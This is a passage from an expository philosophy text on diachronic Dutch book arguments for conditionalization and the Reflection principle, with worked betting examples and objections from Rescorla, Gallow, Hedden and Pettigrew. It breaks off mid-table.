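Suppose a second geologist is studying another field, where she has credence 0.5 in a positive survey. Her credence in oil is 0.6 given a positive survey and 0.4 given a negative one, so it is 0.5 overall. She overreacts to both results, and plans to move to 0.7 or 0.3. The average of these is still 0.5, so D is 0 and the formula gives a loss of nothing. But a bookmaker can make these trades with her:

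- Before the survey, she sells a ticket on "oil and a positive survey" for $0.30, buys one on "oil and a negative survey" for $0.20, and buys one on a positive survey for $0.50.
- After a positive survey, she buys an oil ticket for $0.70.
- After a negative survey, she sells an oil ticket for $0.30.

| | Positive survey | Negative survey |
|---|---|---|
| Trades before the survey | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |
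| Payout on the survey ticket | +$1.00 | $0 |
| Trade after the survey | −$0.70 | +$0.30 |
| Payouts on the other tickets | cancel | cancel |
| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Each of her two mistakes costs her five cents, a gap of 0.1 multiplied by a credence of 0.5. Her plan still meets the average requirement because one mistake raises her expected credence in oil by as much as the other lowers it.

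She would detect such departures if she also applied the average requirement to "oil and a positive survey". Her credence in that claim is 0.3 today. It will be 0.7 after a positive survey and 0 after a negative one, which averages 0.35. For any agent that becomes certain of what it learns, the expected future credence in "A and E" is its credence in E times the credence in A that it plans to have after learning E. This equals its present credence in "A and E" only if the plan follows the ratio formula. An agent must therefore conditionalize to meet the average requirement for every claim, though it can meet the requirement for just the claims it wants to predict without conditionalizing.

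In 1984, van Fraassen proposed a stricter requirement, the Principle of Reflection, which says that an agent's present credence in a claim, on the supposition that her later credence in it will be r, should also be r. The second geologist violates this principle. Her later credence in oil will be 0.7 only if the survey is positive, but her present credence in oil given a positive survey is 0.6. The statistician Michael Goldstein had defended an even stronger condition, and Maher (1992) notes in *Diachronic Rationality* that the same argument supports both.

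Van Fraassen's bets against violations of Reflection are Lewis's bets with "my later credence in oil will be 0.7" in place of "the survey will be positive". Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, argues that this substitution spoils the argument. The bookmaker must now know the agent's later credence to decide whether to place the final bet, and people make mistakes about others' credences and even their own. Suppose the second geologist's credence does rise to 0.7, but the bookmaker thinks it hasn't and leaves out the final bet. If there is no oil, she makes 65 cents on the bets already placed.

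In her case the bookmaker could work out her credence from the survey and her plan. But Reflection also applies to people with no plan, whose credences a bookmaker can't work out from a survey. This seems a good reason to treat the two arguments differently, especially as a sensible person would sometimes distrust their own later credences.

### Why conditionalizing is safe

The argument for conditionalization, like the argument for the probability axioms, needs a converse theorem, which Skyrms proved in 1987. If an agent has coherent credences and plans to update them by conditionalization, no combination of bets before and after the evidence arrives can guarantee it a loss. The theorem assumes a finite list of things the agent might learn, each with a credence above 0.

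The proof shows that the bookmaker gains nothing by waiting. Suppose the first geologist decided to conditionalize after all, and the bookmaker planned to sell her an oil ticket for 60 cents after a positive survey. The bookmaker could get the same result with two trades today, by selling her a ticket on "oil and a positive survey" and buying from her a bet that pays 60 cents if the survey is positive. Each trade costs 30 cents, so no money changes hands now.

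| | Oil ticket bought later for $0.60 | The two trades today |
|---|---|---|
| Positive survey, oil | +$0.40 | $1.00 − $0.60 = +$0.40 |
| Positive survey, no oil | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| Negative survey | $0 | $0 |

The bookmaker can replace every later trade in this way, which turns its whole strategy into a set of bets placed today. The converse theorem of Kemeny and Lehman shows that no such set can guarantee a loss for an agent whose prices today are coherent.

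Applying the same replacement to her original plan shows where her 10 cents went. The later price under that plan is 40 cents, so the matching trade today is a bet that pays 40 cents if the survey is positive, which costs 20 cents. The ticket on "oil and a positive survey" still costs 30 cents. She would therefore pay 10 cents today for a trade that she plans to make for free after the survey.

### Uncertain evidence

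Conditionalization gives no advice to an agent that has glimpsed something white through a dirty window and has only raised its credence in snow from 0.2 to 0.8. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If experience changes an agent's credences in a set of claims E₁, …, Eₙ, exactly one of which is true, its new credence in any other claim A should be

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E₁) × P_new(E₁) + … + P_old(A | Eₙ) × P_new(Eₙ).

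The agent with the late train had credence 1/2 in a late train given snow and 1/8 given no snow. After the glimpse, its credence in a late train should be

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.425.

In the table of snow and trains, the agent scales the top row to add up to 0.8 and the bottom row to add up to 0.2, without changing the proportions within each row. If the window were clean and the new credence in snow were 1, the rule would give 0.5, just as conditionalization does.

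Keeping the proportions means keeping the old conditional credences, which for a coherent agent is equivalent to following Jeffrey's rule, or "probability kinematics" as Jeffrey called it. In *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?*, Armendt shows how to exploit an agent that plans to change its conditional credences. Suppose the agent plans to lower its credence in a late train given snow from 0.5 to 0.3, however clear its glimpse is.

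The night before, the bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on "snow and a late train" for 10 cents and, for 40 cents, a bet that pays 50 cents if there is no snow. In the morning, the bookmaker buys another such ticket from the agent, along with a bet that pays 30 cents if there is no snow. If the agent's credence in snow is now 0.8, the ticket costs 24 cents and the bet costs 6 cents. If it is 0.6, they cost 18 cents and 12 cents. The total is 30 cents either way, so the bookmaker doesn't need to know in advance how clear the glimpse will be.

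The agent has lost 20 cents if it snowed and nothing if it didn't. To make the agent lose in both cases, Armendt's bookmaker also sells it a side bet the night before. The side bet costs 2 cents and pays half the gap, here 10 cents, if it snows. The agent then loses 12 cents if it snowed and 2 cents if it didn't.

The strategy is harder to carry out if the agent plans to lower its conditional credence after a clear glimpse but raise it after a faint one. The bookmaker then has to restrict the bets, for example to clear glimpses, and this works only if the clearness of the glimpse doesn't affect the agent's credence in A given snow. Armendt thinks this independence condition is plausible for most claims. If a coin is fair, for example, the chance of heads on the tenth toss is one half no matter how confident anyone was of its fairness after the ninth.

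The condition can fail when A depends on the agent's own state of mind. For example, whether the agent leaves home early may depend on how sure it is that snow has fallen, and not just on whether snow has fallen. Armendt concludes that an agent can depart from Jeffrey's rule for claims like this without being exploitable. An agent would be wrong to follow the rule mechanically for such claims, so it is a merit of the argument that it doesn't apply to them.

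Skyrms also proved a converse theorem for Jeffrey's rule. But Jeffrey did not think that an agent's conditional credences must always stay the same, and the bets don't show that they must, since a bookmaker can use them only against a change that the agent has planned. Lewis saw no disagreement between Jeffrey and himself, because he was describing an ideal agent that never mistakes its evidence and Jeffrey was advising people who sometimes do.

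### Evidence with a prior probability of zero

Suppose a survey gives an exact reading between 0 and 1, and a geologist treats all possible readings alike. Her credence in any one of them is 0, so the ratio formula can't determine what her credence in oil should be once she knows the reading. This is common in science, because length, mass and temperature all vary continuously.

Rescorla's *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* extends the results of Lewis and Skyrms to such cases. His rule uses Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability, and it applies to the plan as a whole instead of to one reading at a time. The plan must give coherent credences after every reading and depend only on what the agent learns. In addition, for any range of readings, the agent's present credence that A is true and the reading is in the range must equal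 its present credence that the reading is in the range, multiplied by the average credence in A that it plans to have across the range.

Suppose the geologist's present credence is 0.375 that there is oil and the reading is above 0.5. If she plans to set her credence in oil equal to the reading, her average credence across the upper half of the scale will be 0.75. Multiplying this by 0.5 gives 0.375, as required. If she plans to subtract 0.1 from every reading above 0.5, the result is only 0.325, and a bookmaker can make five cents:

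1. Before the survey, it sells her a ticket on "oil and a reading above 0.5" for $0.375.
2. It pays her $0.325 for a promise that, if the reading is above 0.5, she will hand over whatever her price for an oil ticket then is.
3. If the reading is above 0.5, it buys an oil ticket from her at that price.

Assuming countable additivity, Rescorla proves that his rule is the only one that avoids a sure loss in learning situations of this kind. The requirement about averages leaves some freedom, because the geologist could plan an absurd credence for a reading of exactly 0.7 without changing the average over any range. This fits Lewis's formula, in which the loss is the gap multiplied by the credence in the evidence, because the credence in that exact reading is 0.

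Rescorla accepts that real instruments rarely, if ever, give infinitely precise readings. If a geologist learns only that the reading is between 0.70 and 0.71, and she gave that credence 0.01, she can use the ratio formula as usual.

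## When the argument for updating by Bayes' rule fails

The geologist who planned to stop at a credence of 0.4 in oil lost 10 cents because the bookmaker knew her plan before the survey. Suppose instead that she has no plan and will decide what to think when she sees the result. Her credence in oil given a positive survey is still 0.6. The bookmaker guesses that she will be too cautious and sells her the same three bets for 70 cents. If the survey is positive and her credence jumps to 0.8, the bookmaker must pay 80 cents to buy back the oil ticket, which leaves her 30 cents ahead. If the bookmaker doesn't buy it back, she makes 50 cents if there is oil.

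Van Fraassen pointed this out in 1989. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the argument then supports only a weaker norm than conditionalization, namely that an agent should not commit itself in advance to some other way of updating. An agent with no plan obeys this norm whatever it ends up believing, so even one that picks new credences at random after seeing the evidence would be safe.

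An agent can still lose money without being fully committed to a plan. Suppose the geologist thinks there is a 75% chance that, after a positive survey, her credence in oil will stop at 0.4. The bookmaker can then bet with her on "the survey is positive and her credence stops at 0.4", to which she gives a credence of 0.375. If her credence in oil given that claim is 0.6, Lewis's formula gives a sure loss of 0.2 × 0.375, or 7.5 cents. But this requires her to have a definite credence that she will depart from conditionalization in this way, and nothing in the argument says she must have one.

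An unplanned departure from Bayes' rule can even seem sensible. In *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2018), Fuchs and Schack imagine a physicist who measures 4,000 photons from a device he built and records each result as 0 or 1. He initially believes that the order of the results doesn't matter. About half are zeros, so if he conditionalizes, his credence that the next result will be 1 is about 1/2. He then notices that his results match the first 4,000 binary digits of π. Suspecting a practical joke, he adopts a credence of 0.99 that the next result will match the next digit. Fuchs and Schack argue that this is coherent, because the betting argument constrains what he expects to believe later, not what he actually comes to believe.

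The trouble comes from the physicist's starting credences. If he had given even a one in a trillion credence to the possibility that a colleague had rigged the device to produce π, conditionalizing would have made him almost certain of it, because the chance of 4,000 matches by luck is far below one in a trillion. He had left that possibility out, and conditionalizing can't add it. The example is a good reason to let people reconsider their starting credences, but it gives them little reason to ignore the rule when those credences already cover what happened.

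### Evidence that overlaps

An agent can also lose money by conditionalizing. Suppose that one of three outcomes has occurred, and the agent has credence 1/3 in each. It will learn either "1 or 2" or "2 or 3", and nothing else. If it conditionalizes, its credence in outcome 2 will rise to 1/2 in either case. A bookmaker can therefore pay the agent $1/3 now for a ticket worth $1 if outcome 2 occurred, and sell it back for $1/2 after the agent updates. The agent loses $1/6 whatever happens, and the bookmaker doesn't need to know what the agent learned.

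Lewis's argument doesn't cover this case, because both things the agent might learn are true if outcome 2 occurred. The agent can't solve the problem by raising its credence in outcome 2 to 1/2 in advance, because conditionalizing would then raise it to 2/3, and a starting credence of 2/3 would rise to 4/5. Conditionalizing would leave only credences of 0 and 1 unchanged, and the agent has no evidence for either.

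Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* describes an experiment in which an object is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. Participants will either see its colour in a lit room or feel its shape in a dark one. Before they go in, a reliable friend tells each of them something about what they will learn. Suppose each participant still has credence 1/3 in each of the three possibilities afterwards.

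| What the participant might learn | Can both be true? | Is conditionalizing safe? |
|---|---|---|
| "It is green" or "it is blue" | No | Yes |
| "It is a cube" or "it is a sphere" | No | Yes |
| "It is green" or "it is a sphere" | Yes | No |

A participant in the first row and one in the third may both learn that the object is green. They had the same credences beforehand, so conditionalization gives them the same new credences, but only the one in the third row is exploitable. Gallow concludes that if rationality requires avoiding sure losses, the right response to evidence can't depend only on the evidence and one's earlier credences. The same problem affects Jeffrey's rule when each possible experience would make the agent more confident in one of two overlapping claims.

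Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield have defended the reply that the agent should conditionalize on having learned its evidence. Suppose that if outcome 2 occurred, the agent has a 1/2 chance of learning "1 or 2". The probability that it learns "1 or 2" is then 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and the probability that outcome 2 occurred and it learns this is 1/6. After learning "1 or 2", its credence in outcome 2 should therefore be 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. This is the same as its original credence, so the bookmaker makes nothing.

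The Monty Hall problem shows why this reply is attractive. A prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 2. The host, who knows where the prize is, then opens an empty door from the other two, choosing at random if both are empty. If he opens door 3, the contestant learns that the prize is behind door 1 or door 2. Conditionalizing on that alone would give door 2 a credence of 1/2, but the contestant has also learned that the host opened door 3. Conditionalizing on this as well leaves the credence at 1/3, which is how often the contestant's first choice wins.

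Gallow objects that this reply works only if the agent can tell exactly what it has learned. The contestant can, but this means the possible pieces of evidence were "the host opened door 1" and "the host opened door 3", which never overlapped. An agent that can't tell exactly what it has learned would be unjustified in becoming certain about what that was. To show that such agents are possible, Gallow uses Timothy Williamson's example of someone who glimpses a distant clock with no numbers on it. Suppose the most she learns about the hand is that it points somewhere between two and four o'clock, inclusive. She knows that if the hand were exactly at four, her eyesight would be too poor to rule out every position beyond four. If she always knew what her evidence was, she could infer that the hand was not at four, so she would have learned something more precise than we supposed.

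The reply therefore covers many cases but not all, and the betting argument supports conditionalization only when the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. Anyone who keeps the argument must accept that the right response to evidence can depend on what else the agent might have learned. Gallow leaves open both accepting this and giving up the argument. The right response does seem to depend on what else the agent might have learned in the Monty Hall problem. If the host had always opened door 3 when the prize was behind door 2, seeing him open it should have raised the contestant's credence in door 2 to 1/2.

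### Deferring to one's future credences

The same betting strategy supports van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, which requires an agent to defer to its later credences. Many philosophers think this principle is false, which casts doubt on the strategy.

Talbott's counterexample is about forgetting. Someone who ate spaghetti last night has credence 0.99 that she did. She eats spaghetti about one night in ten, and expects that in a year she will have forgotten this dinner and have credence 0.1 that it was spaghetti. Reflection requires her credence today to be 0.1 as well, on the supposition that her later credence will be 0.1. This would be absurd, since she remembers the meal. But if she is certain her credence will fall to 0.1, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket that pays $1 if she ate spaghetti for 99 cents today and buy it back for 10 cents next year.

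In *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, Christensen (1991) describes someone who has taken a drug called LSQ, which in an hour will make him believe that he can fly. It has no other effects. He should not become confident now that he can fly just because he knows he will be confident in an hour. A bookmaker could buy from him, for almost nothing, a ticket that pays a dollar if he can fly, and sell it back to him for almost a dollar once the drug has taken effect.

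Forgetting is a problem for conditionalization too. Mahtani considers someone who is certain that he is eating meatballs, learns nothing relevant over the next year, and forgets the meal. Conditionalizing on what he learned would leave him certain that he had eaten meatballs. She suggests restricting the principle to agents that have gained evidence without losing any. Which version the betting argument supports then depends on whether we allow the bookmaker to know how the agent would respond to losing evidence.

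Fuchs and Schack defend Reflection. They imagine someone who is certain he will get drunk this evening. His credence that he would cause an accident by driving home drunk is one in a hundred, but he knows that once he is drunk, his credence will be one in a million. They agree that he should not adopt the drunken credence now. In their view, Reflection shows that his credences conflict but doesn't determine which to change, so he could resolve the conflict by deciding not to drink. He could also give his car keys to a friend, which would leave him incoherent but unable to act on the incoherence.

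This is good advice for the driver, but a less convincing defence of the principle. It would be odd to call the spaghetti eater's credences defective because she doesn't keep a diary of her dinners. Her credence today matches her evidence, and her credence in a year may match the evidence she still has. The bookmaker profits only because she will have lost some of today's evidence by then.

### Separating Reflection from conditionalization

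Christensen responds to the counterexamples by rejecting betting arguments that compare credences at different times. Suppose a wife has credence 0.7 in rain, her husband has credence 0.4, and they share a bank account. A bookmaker can sell her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains for 70 cents and buy the same kind of ticket from him for 40 cents, so the account loses 30 cents whether or not it rains. We would not conclude that either of them is irrational. Christensen thinks a person's earlier and later credences can also differ without making the person irrational, in which case the bets support neither Reflection nor conditionalization.

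Fuchs and Schack reply that a couple who can lose money like this have a reason to talk and try to agree. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, doubts that Christensen can reject only some of these arguments. Miller compares disagreements between people, and conflicts within one person, to a computer fault in which one component sends different values to different observers and nothing corrects it. If such a fault doesn't count against the couple, it is hard to see why it should count against a single agent at one time. For example, a bookmaker exploits the agent with different prices at work and at home just as it exploits the couple.

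The comparison seems fair for forgetting, which the agent doesn't choose, but less so for a planned update. The geologist decides what her own credence will be, while the wife doesn't decide what her husband will believe. Before the survey, the geologist both plans to have a credence of 0.4 in oil if the result is positive and thinks that oil would then be 60% likely.

Christopher Hitchcock's test is instead whether the bookmaker has to know more than the agent. In the spaghetti case, the bookmaker may have to use information that the agent has forgotten, and exploiting someone by knowing more than they do doesn't show that they are irrational. But the drug leaves its victim's memory intact, so a bookmaker with no extra information can still exploit him. Hitchcock accepts that his test doesn't deal with such cases.

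Other philosophers have looked for a difference in the bets themselves. Mahtani's example is Delia, who has credence 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She also has credence 0.2 that by 10 pm she will be drunk enough to have credence 0.9 that they are. Supposing that this will happen, her present credence that kebabs are healthy is still 0.7. A bookmaker offers her three bets.

| | Credence at 10 pm is 0.9 | Credence at 10 pm is not 0.9 |
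|---|---|---|
| Buys for $0.04 a bet that pays $0.20 if her credence is 0.9 | +$0.16 | −$0.04 |
| Sells a ticket on "kebabs are healthy" for $0.70, with a refund if her credence is not 0.9 | +$0.70 | $0 |
| At 10 pm, buys a ticket on "kebabs are healthy" | −$0.90 | no trade |
| Total, after the ticket payouts cancel | −$0.04 | −$0.04 |

Rachael Briggs argues that such bets reveal incoherence only if they would lose money in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has different credences and would not accept the bets. Suppose all three of Delia's bets were in force in a world where she stays sober and kebabs are healthy. She would lose 4 cents on the first bet, get a refund on the second and make 10 cents on the third, for a profit of 6 cents. Briggs therefore thinks that Delia's bets reveal self-doubt rather than incoherence.

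Mahtani compares her with Fred, a student who plans to overreact to an experiment. His credence in his hypothesis given a positive result is 0.7, but he plans to raise his credence in the hypothesis to 0.9 if the result is positive. His credence that it will be positive is 0.2. A bookmaker can exploit him with the same bets, replacing "her credence at 10 pm is 0.9" with "the result is positive". These bets would also make him 6 cents in a world where the result is negative and the hypothesis is true. To count Fred as incoherent, Briggs has to exclude worlds where the agent's evidence is false. Mahtani argues that this draws the line between coherent and incoherent agents in the wrong place.

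Mahtani's own test requires the bets to lose money under every interpretation of the non-logical words. Suppose "credence" meant half of what we call credence. The sentence "Delia's credence at 10 pm is 0.9" would then be false even when a bookmaker could see her buying tickets for 90 cents. The bookmaker would have to refund the second bet but would still have sold her the third, and Delia could profit. Fred's bets involve no claims about his own credences, and he loses however we interpret the words. But the bookmaker must also know how Fred plans to update, and Mahtani leaves open whether the bookmaker should have this information.

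Rescorla agrees with her about Reflection but rejects her test, because people bet on what sentences mean, not on uninterpreted strings of words. A bet on one claim doesn't become a bet on another just because the same sentence could have expressed it. He objects instead, as he did about the second geologist, that the bookmaker may misread Delia's credence at 10 pm and so fail to offer the third bet at the right time.

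Agents can also be wrong about other evidence, and Lewis's original bets depend on their being right. Suppose the survey was negative, but the geologist and the bookmaker both misread it as positive. In Rescorla's repaired strategy, the bookmaker offers to buy an oil ticket from her for 40 cents after the survey, whichever result they think they saw, on the condition that they cancel the trade if the survey was in fact negative. She accepts either way, because 40 cents is her price if she thinks the survey was positive, and she expects them to cancel if she thinks it was negative. She now loses 10 cents even if they misread the result.

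The argument that violating Reflection exposes an agent to sure losses can't be repaired in the same way. Rescorla proves that an agent who violates Reflection is still not exploitable in this wider range of cases if she has coherent credences and conditionalizes on whatever she becomes certain of. Suppose Delia becomes certain at 10 pm that her credence that kebabs are healthy is 0.9. If she conditionalizes on this, her credence stays at 0.7. She is then wrong about her own credence, but she won't pay 90 cents for the ticket, so the bookmaker's strategy fails.

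This also explains the LSQ case reasonably well. The man loses money because the drug will make him confident that he can fly, which conditionalizing on his evidence would not do. He is right to distrust that later opinion now. Richard Pettigrew similarly blames the loss on the agent's failure to conditionalize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that someone who violates Reflection is exploitable whether or not they have adopted an updating rule, but this assumes that the bookmaker can tell what the person's later credences are. Rescorla claims only that the argument for conditionalization can't be turned into an argument for Reflection, not that the argument for conditionalization succeeds.

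### Agents that look ahead

An agent that knows how its credences will change may also foresee the loss. Fuchs and Schack describe an investor who buys 500 shares at $20 each, changes his mind overnight, and sells them for $18 each. He loses $1,000 without acting irrationally. But if he had been certain on the first day that he would think $18 a fair price on the second, paying $20 would have been foolish.

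Isaac Levi and Maher used this kind of foresight to criticise the betting argument. The geologist knows that she will sell an oil ticket for 40 cents if the survey is positive, so she can work out that she will lose 10 cents if she buys the first three bets. Each bet looks fair on its own, but she has no reason to consider them separately. She can refuse all three and avoid the loss without changing her updating plan.

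According to Miller, Talbott thinks that only losses the agent is aware of count against its rationality. If that were right and agents could always refuse the losses they foresaw, the betting argument could not use any loss to show that an agent is irrational.

Skyrms replied that looking ahead doesn't make an agent safe. The bookmaker can offer the last trade whether or not the geologist took the first three bets.

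| | She takes the first three bets | She refuses them |
|---|---|---|
| The last trade is available only if she took the others | Certain loss of $0.10 | No loss |
| The last trade is available in any case | Certain loss of $0.10 | Expected loss of $0.10 |

In the bottom row, refusing the first three bets no longer protects her. If the survey is positive, she will still sell for 40 cents a ticket that she now thinks would be worth 60 cents. This has a 0.5 chance of happening, so her expected loss is 10 cents. The first three bets replace this expected loss with a certain loss of the same size. If the bookmaker improves every trade by two cents in her favour, she will expect to lose 9 cents by refusing those bets and only 3 cents by accepting them. She therefore accepts, knowing that she will lose 4 cents after a negative survey and 2 cents after a positive one.

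She could avoid the loss by making sure she won't sell the ticket for 40 cents, just as the drinker gives away his keys. By her present credences, preventing the sale is worth up to 10 cents. But changing her plan and conditionalizing costs nothing, and if she can do that, she has a reason to, because she already thinks the later sale would be a bad trade. This version of the argument works even if she notices what the bookmaker is doing. It gives no reason to conditionalize to someone who has already taken LSQ, because he can't choose what he will believe in an hour.

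Igor Douven has also defended non-Bayesian updating by arguing that we should judge an updating rule together with the rules an agent uses to make decisions. An updating rule that leads to a sure loss with one betting policy may be safe with another. For example, the agent with the bag of coins lost 4 cents because it sold a ticket on the double-headed coin for 20 cents before the tosses and bought one for 60 cents after adding its bonus for two heads. If it had charged 24 cents for the first ticket, to allow for the bonus, the bookmaker would have broken even. The agent could instead charge 20 cents before the tosses and pay only 50 cents afterwards, leaving the bonus out of its prices.

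Both policies prevent the sure loss, so Douven is right that a non-Bayesian rule need not make an agent exploitable. But under both, the agent trades at the prices of someone who conditionalizes. With the higher starting price, the agent will pay 24 cents for a ticket it values at 20, and anyone who knows that one coin in five is double-headed can profit on average by selling it more of these tickets. With the lower later price, the agent bets sensibly, but its extra confidence in the best explanation does not affect what it will pay.

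## Whether an exploitable agent loses money

The agent with credences of 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain loses two cents only if it is willing to trade at prices equal to its credences, someone offers to sell it both tickets, and it still wants the second ticket after buying the first. Critics of the betting argument have questioned each of these conditions.

### Refusing to bet

The agent can decline the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can't assume agents always accept fair bets, because they don't. Ramsey mentioned a "reluctance to bother with trifles", and large stakes bring other worries, which is why de Finetti wanted to limit them. Darrell Rowbottom noted that timing also matters, because the seller of a ticket collects money now and may have to pay later, while the buyer pays now and waits for any payout. If the rain tickets paid out in a year and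 money earned 5% interest, an agent with credence 0.51 should pay at most about 48.6 cents for one. It would sell a ticket at 51 cents but wouldn't buy one at that price.

The agent may also never meet a bookmaker. Alan Hájek's survey, also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, compares the threat of exploitation to the possibility of dying painfully in Venice. Only people who go to Venice face that possibility, but that is hardly a reason to stay away. The seriousness of the threat depends on how likely the loss is and how large it would be. If an agent has a one in a thousand chance of meeting a bookmaker who would take $20 from it, its expected loss is two cents, and it might reasonably decide not to spend an afternoon correcting its credences.

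An agent with inconsistent credences may avoid a sure loss even if it usually bets in line with them. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* gives the example of an agent with a credence of 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 claims, exactly one of which is true. A bookmaker who buys a ticket on every claim from this agent pays about 99.9 cents in total and collects $1. But if each credence independently has only a 99% chance of leading to the matching sale, the chance of all 1,000 sales is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If even one ticket goes unsold, the agent might come out ahead, because that ticket could be the winner.

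Some defenders of the argument therefore consider an agent that has to bet. It must post a price for every ticket, and an opponent then decides which tickets to buy or sell and how many. If the opponent plays to win, the agent is certain to lose money if its prices are incoherent, but can avoid a sure loss by posting coherent ones.

The prices an agent should post may differ from its credences. Suppose an agent knows that a mathematical claim is either provable or refutable but has no idea which. It must post a price at which it will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if the claim is true, and its opponent knows the answer. If it posts 50 cents, it will lose 50 cents on every ticket. If it posts $1, it will lose $1 per ticket if the claim is false and nothing if it is true. With no limit on the number of tickets, posting 50 cents guarantees ruin, while posting $1 carries only a 50% chance of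 ruin. The agent therefore has good reason to post $1, even though it has no reason to become certain of the claim.

### Bets that guarantee a gain

A bookmaker could instead buy both rain tickets from the agent at 51 cents each. The agent would then receive $1.02 and pay out $1, for a certain gain of two cents. Hájek calls a set of bets that guarantees the agent a gain a Czech book. Any set of bets that guarantees an incoherent agent a loss can be reversed to guarantee it a gain, as long as the agent buys and sells at the same prices. The possibility of a sure gain therefore seems to be as good a reason to be incoherent as the possibility of a sure loss is to be coherent.

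According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek removes this symmetry by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will then also sell the two tickets at 51 cents each and make the same two cents. An agent with credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain would sell only the no-rain ticket, but would expect to make 41 cents. Coherent agents can therefore take advantage of generous offers too, but only incoherent agents will buy both tickets at 51 cents each.

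This repair works unless someone rewards incoherence itself. A benefactor might make generous offers only to agents whose prices are incoherent, which would give an agent a reason to post such prices, just as a bribe would. Ordinary bookmakers have no motive to do this.

### Taking the bets together

An agent that would accept either of two bets alone may still refuse to take both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might stake $2 on either bet for a chance to win the price of a newspaper, but he won't take both and risk having to walk home.

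Frederic Schick and others have objected to the Package Principle for similar reasons. Hájek describes two more ways bets can affect each other. Two prizes that are each too small to pay for a bus ticket may be worth little separately but a lot if they cover the fare together. Placing one bet may also change the chance of winning another. A man might be confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but if she hates him betting on politics, placing a bet on Labour should make him less confident about her mood.

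Some defenders reply that the prizes should be in units of utility instead of dollars, so that each unit is worth as much as the last. Hájek points out that utility is usually defined through rules for rational preference like Ramsey's, which already lead to coherent credences, so the bets would be unnecessary.

The principle is even harder to defend when there are infinitely many bets. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. She does better to eat any given piece than to skip it, yet eating all of them would be a disaster. They conclude that a perfectly rational agent can be open to an infinite Dutch book. If so, the loss facing the agent that gives every whole number a credence of 0 doesn't show that it is irrational.

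An agent that values the rain ticket and the no-rain ticket at 51 cents each on their own can avoid a sure loss by considering them together. Once it has bought the rain ticket, adding the no-rain ticket would guarantee it a dollar. The no-rain ticket is then worth only 49 cents more to the agent, so it refuses to pay 51. However, its price for each ticket depends on which one it is offered first. If the bookmaker had started with the no-rain ticket, the agent would have paid 51 cents for it and at most 49 for the rain ticket.

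*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* defends considering beliefs together before acting on them, using the example of a used car. A buyer believes that the car is two years old, which is a reason to pay £5,000 for it, and that it has done 200,000 miles, which is a reason to sell it for £500. The buyer would lose £4,500 by acting on these reasons one at a time, but there is nothing wrong with having both beliefs. The buyer needs to consider them together before naming a price. However, the car's age and mileage together suggest a sensible price, whereas credences of 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain don't determine the value of a ticket that pays out if it rains unless the agent also has a rule for combining them.

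### Hedden's objection

Brian Hedden's way of valuing a ticket, which uses the agent's credences in both P and not-P, is such a rule. If those credences are p and q, buying a ticket on P for x dollars has an expected value of

p(1 − x) − qx,

which is zero when x = p / (p + q). By the same reasoning, the most the agent should pay for a ticket on not-P is q / (p + q). These two prices always add up to 1.

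| Credence in P | Credence in not-P | Price of the P ticket | Price of the not-P ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | $0.545 | $0.455 |
| 1 | 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | $0.429 | $0.571 |
| 0 | 0 | Any | Any |

A bookmaker can't use these two tickets to exploit the incoherent agent in the first row, or the agent in the second row, which is certain of both claims but will pay only 50 cents for each ticket. The agent in the last row is an exception. It has credence 0 in both claims, so it gives every bet an expected value of zero and has no objection to paying $1 for each ticket.

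The philosopher Pruss explains the idea by calculating what a guaranteed sum is worth to an incoherent agent. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in P and 0.6 in not-P, and can pay $5.50 for a ticket that pays $10 if P is true. The ticket seems to be worth 0.6 × 10 = $6, more than its price. But if we value the $5.50 in the same way, counting it both if P is true and if P is false, it is worth 0.6 × 5.50 + 0.6 × 5.50 = $6.60, so the agent should keep its money.

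Some incoherent agents are still exploitable. If the agent with credence 0.3 in rain and 0.5 in "rain and wind" also has credence 0.7 in the negation of the first claim and 0.5 in the negation of the second, Hedden's formula doesn't change its prices, and the agent loses 20 cents as before. Hedden accepts that the betting argument works against agents like this one, whose credences in each claim and its negation add up to 1.

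He also describes an incoherent agent that no finite or infinite set of bets can exploit. The agent considers three possibilities, W1, W2 and W3, exactly one of which is true. Its credence is 0.7 in W1, 0.8 in "W1 or W2", 0.8 in "W1 or W3", and 0.9 in the claim that one of the three is true. It has credence 0 in every claim that is false if W1 is true. This agent won't accept any bet that would lose money if W1 is true, because it gives no weight to what it might win if W1 is false. A Dutch book must lose the agent money in every case, including W1, so no Dutch book against this agent exists.

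### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew (2018) replies in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* that when the agent chooses between two options, it can still pick one that is bound to leave it worse off.

| | W1 | W2 | W3 | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

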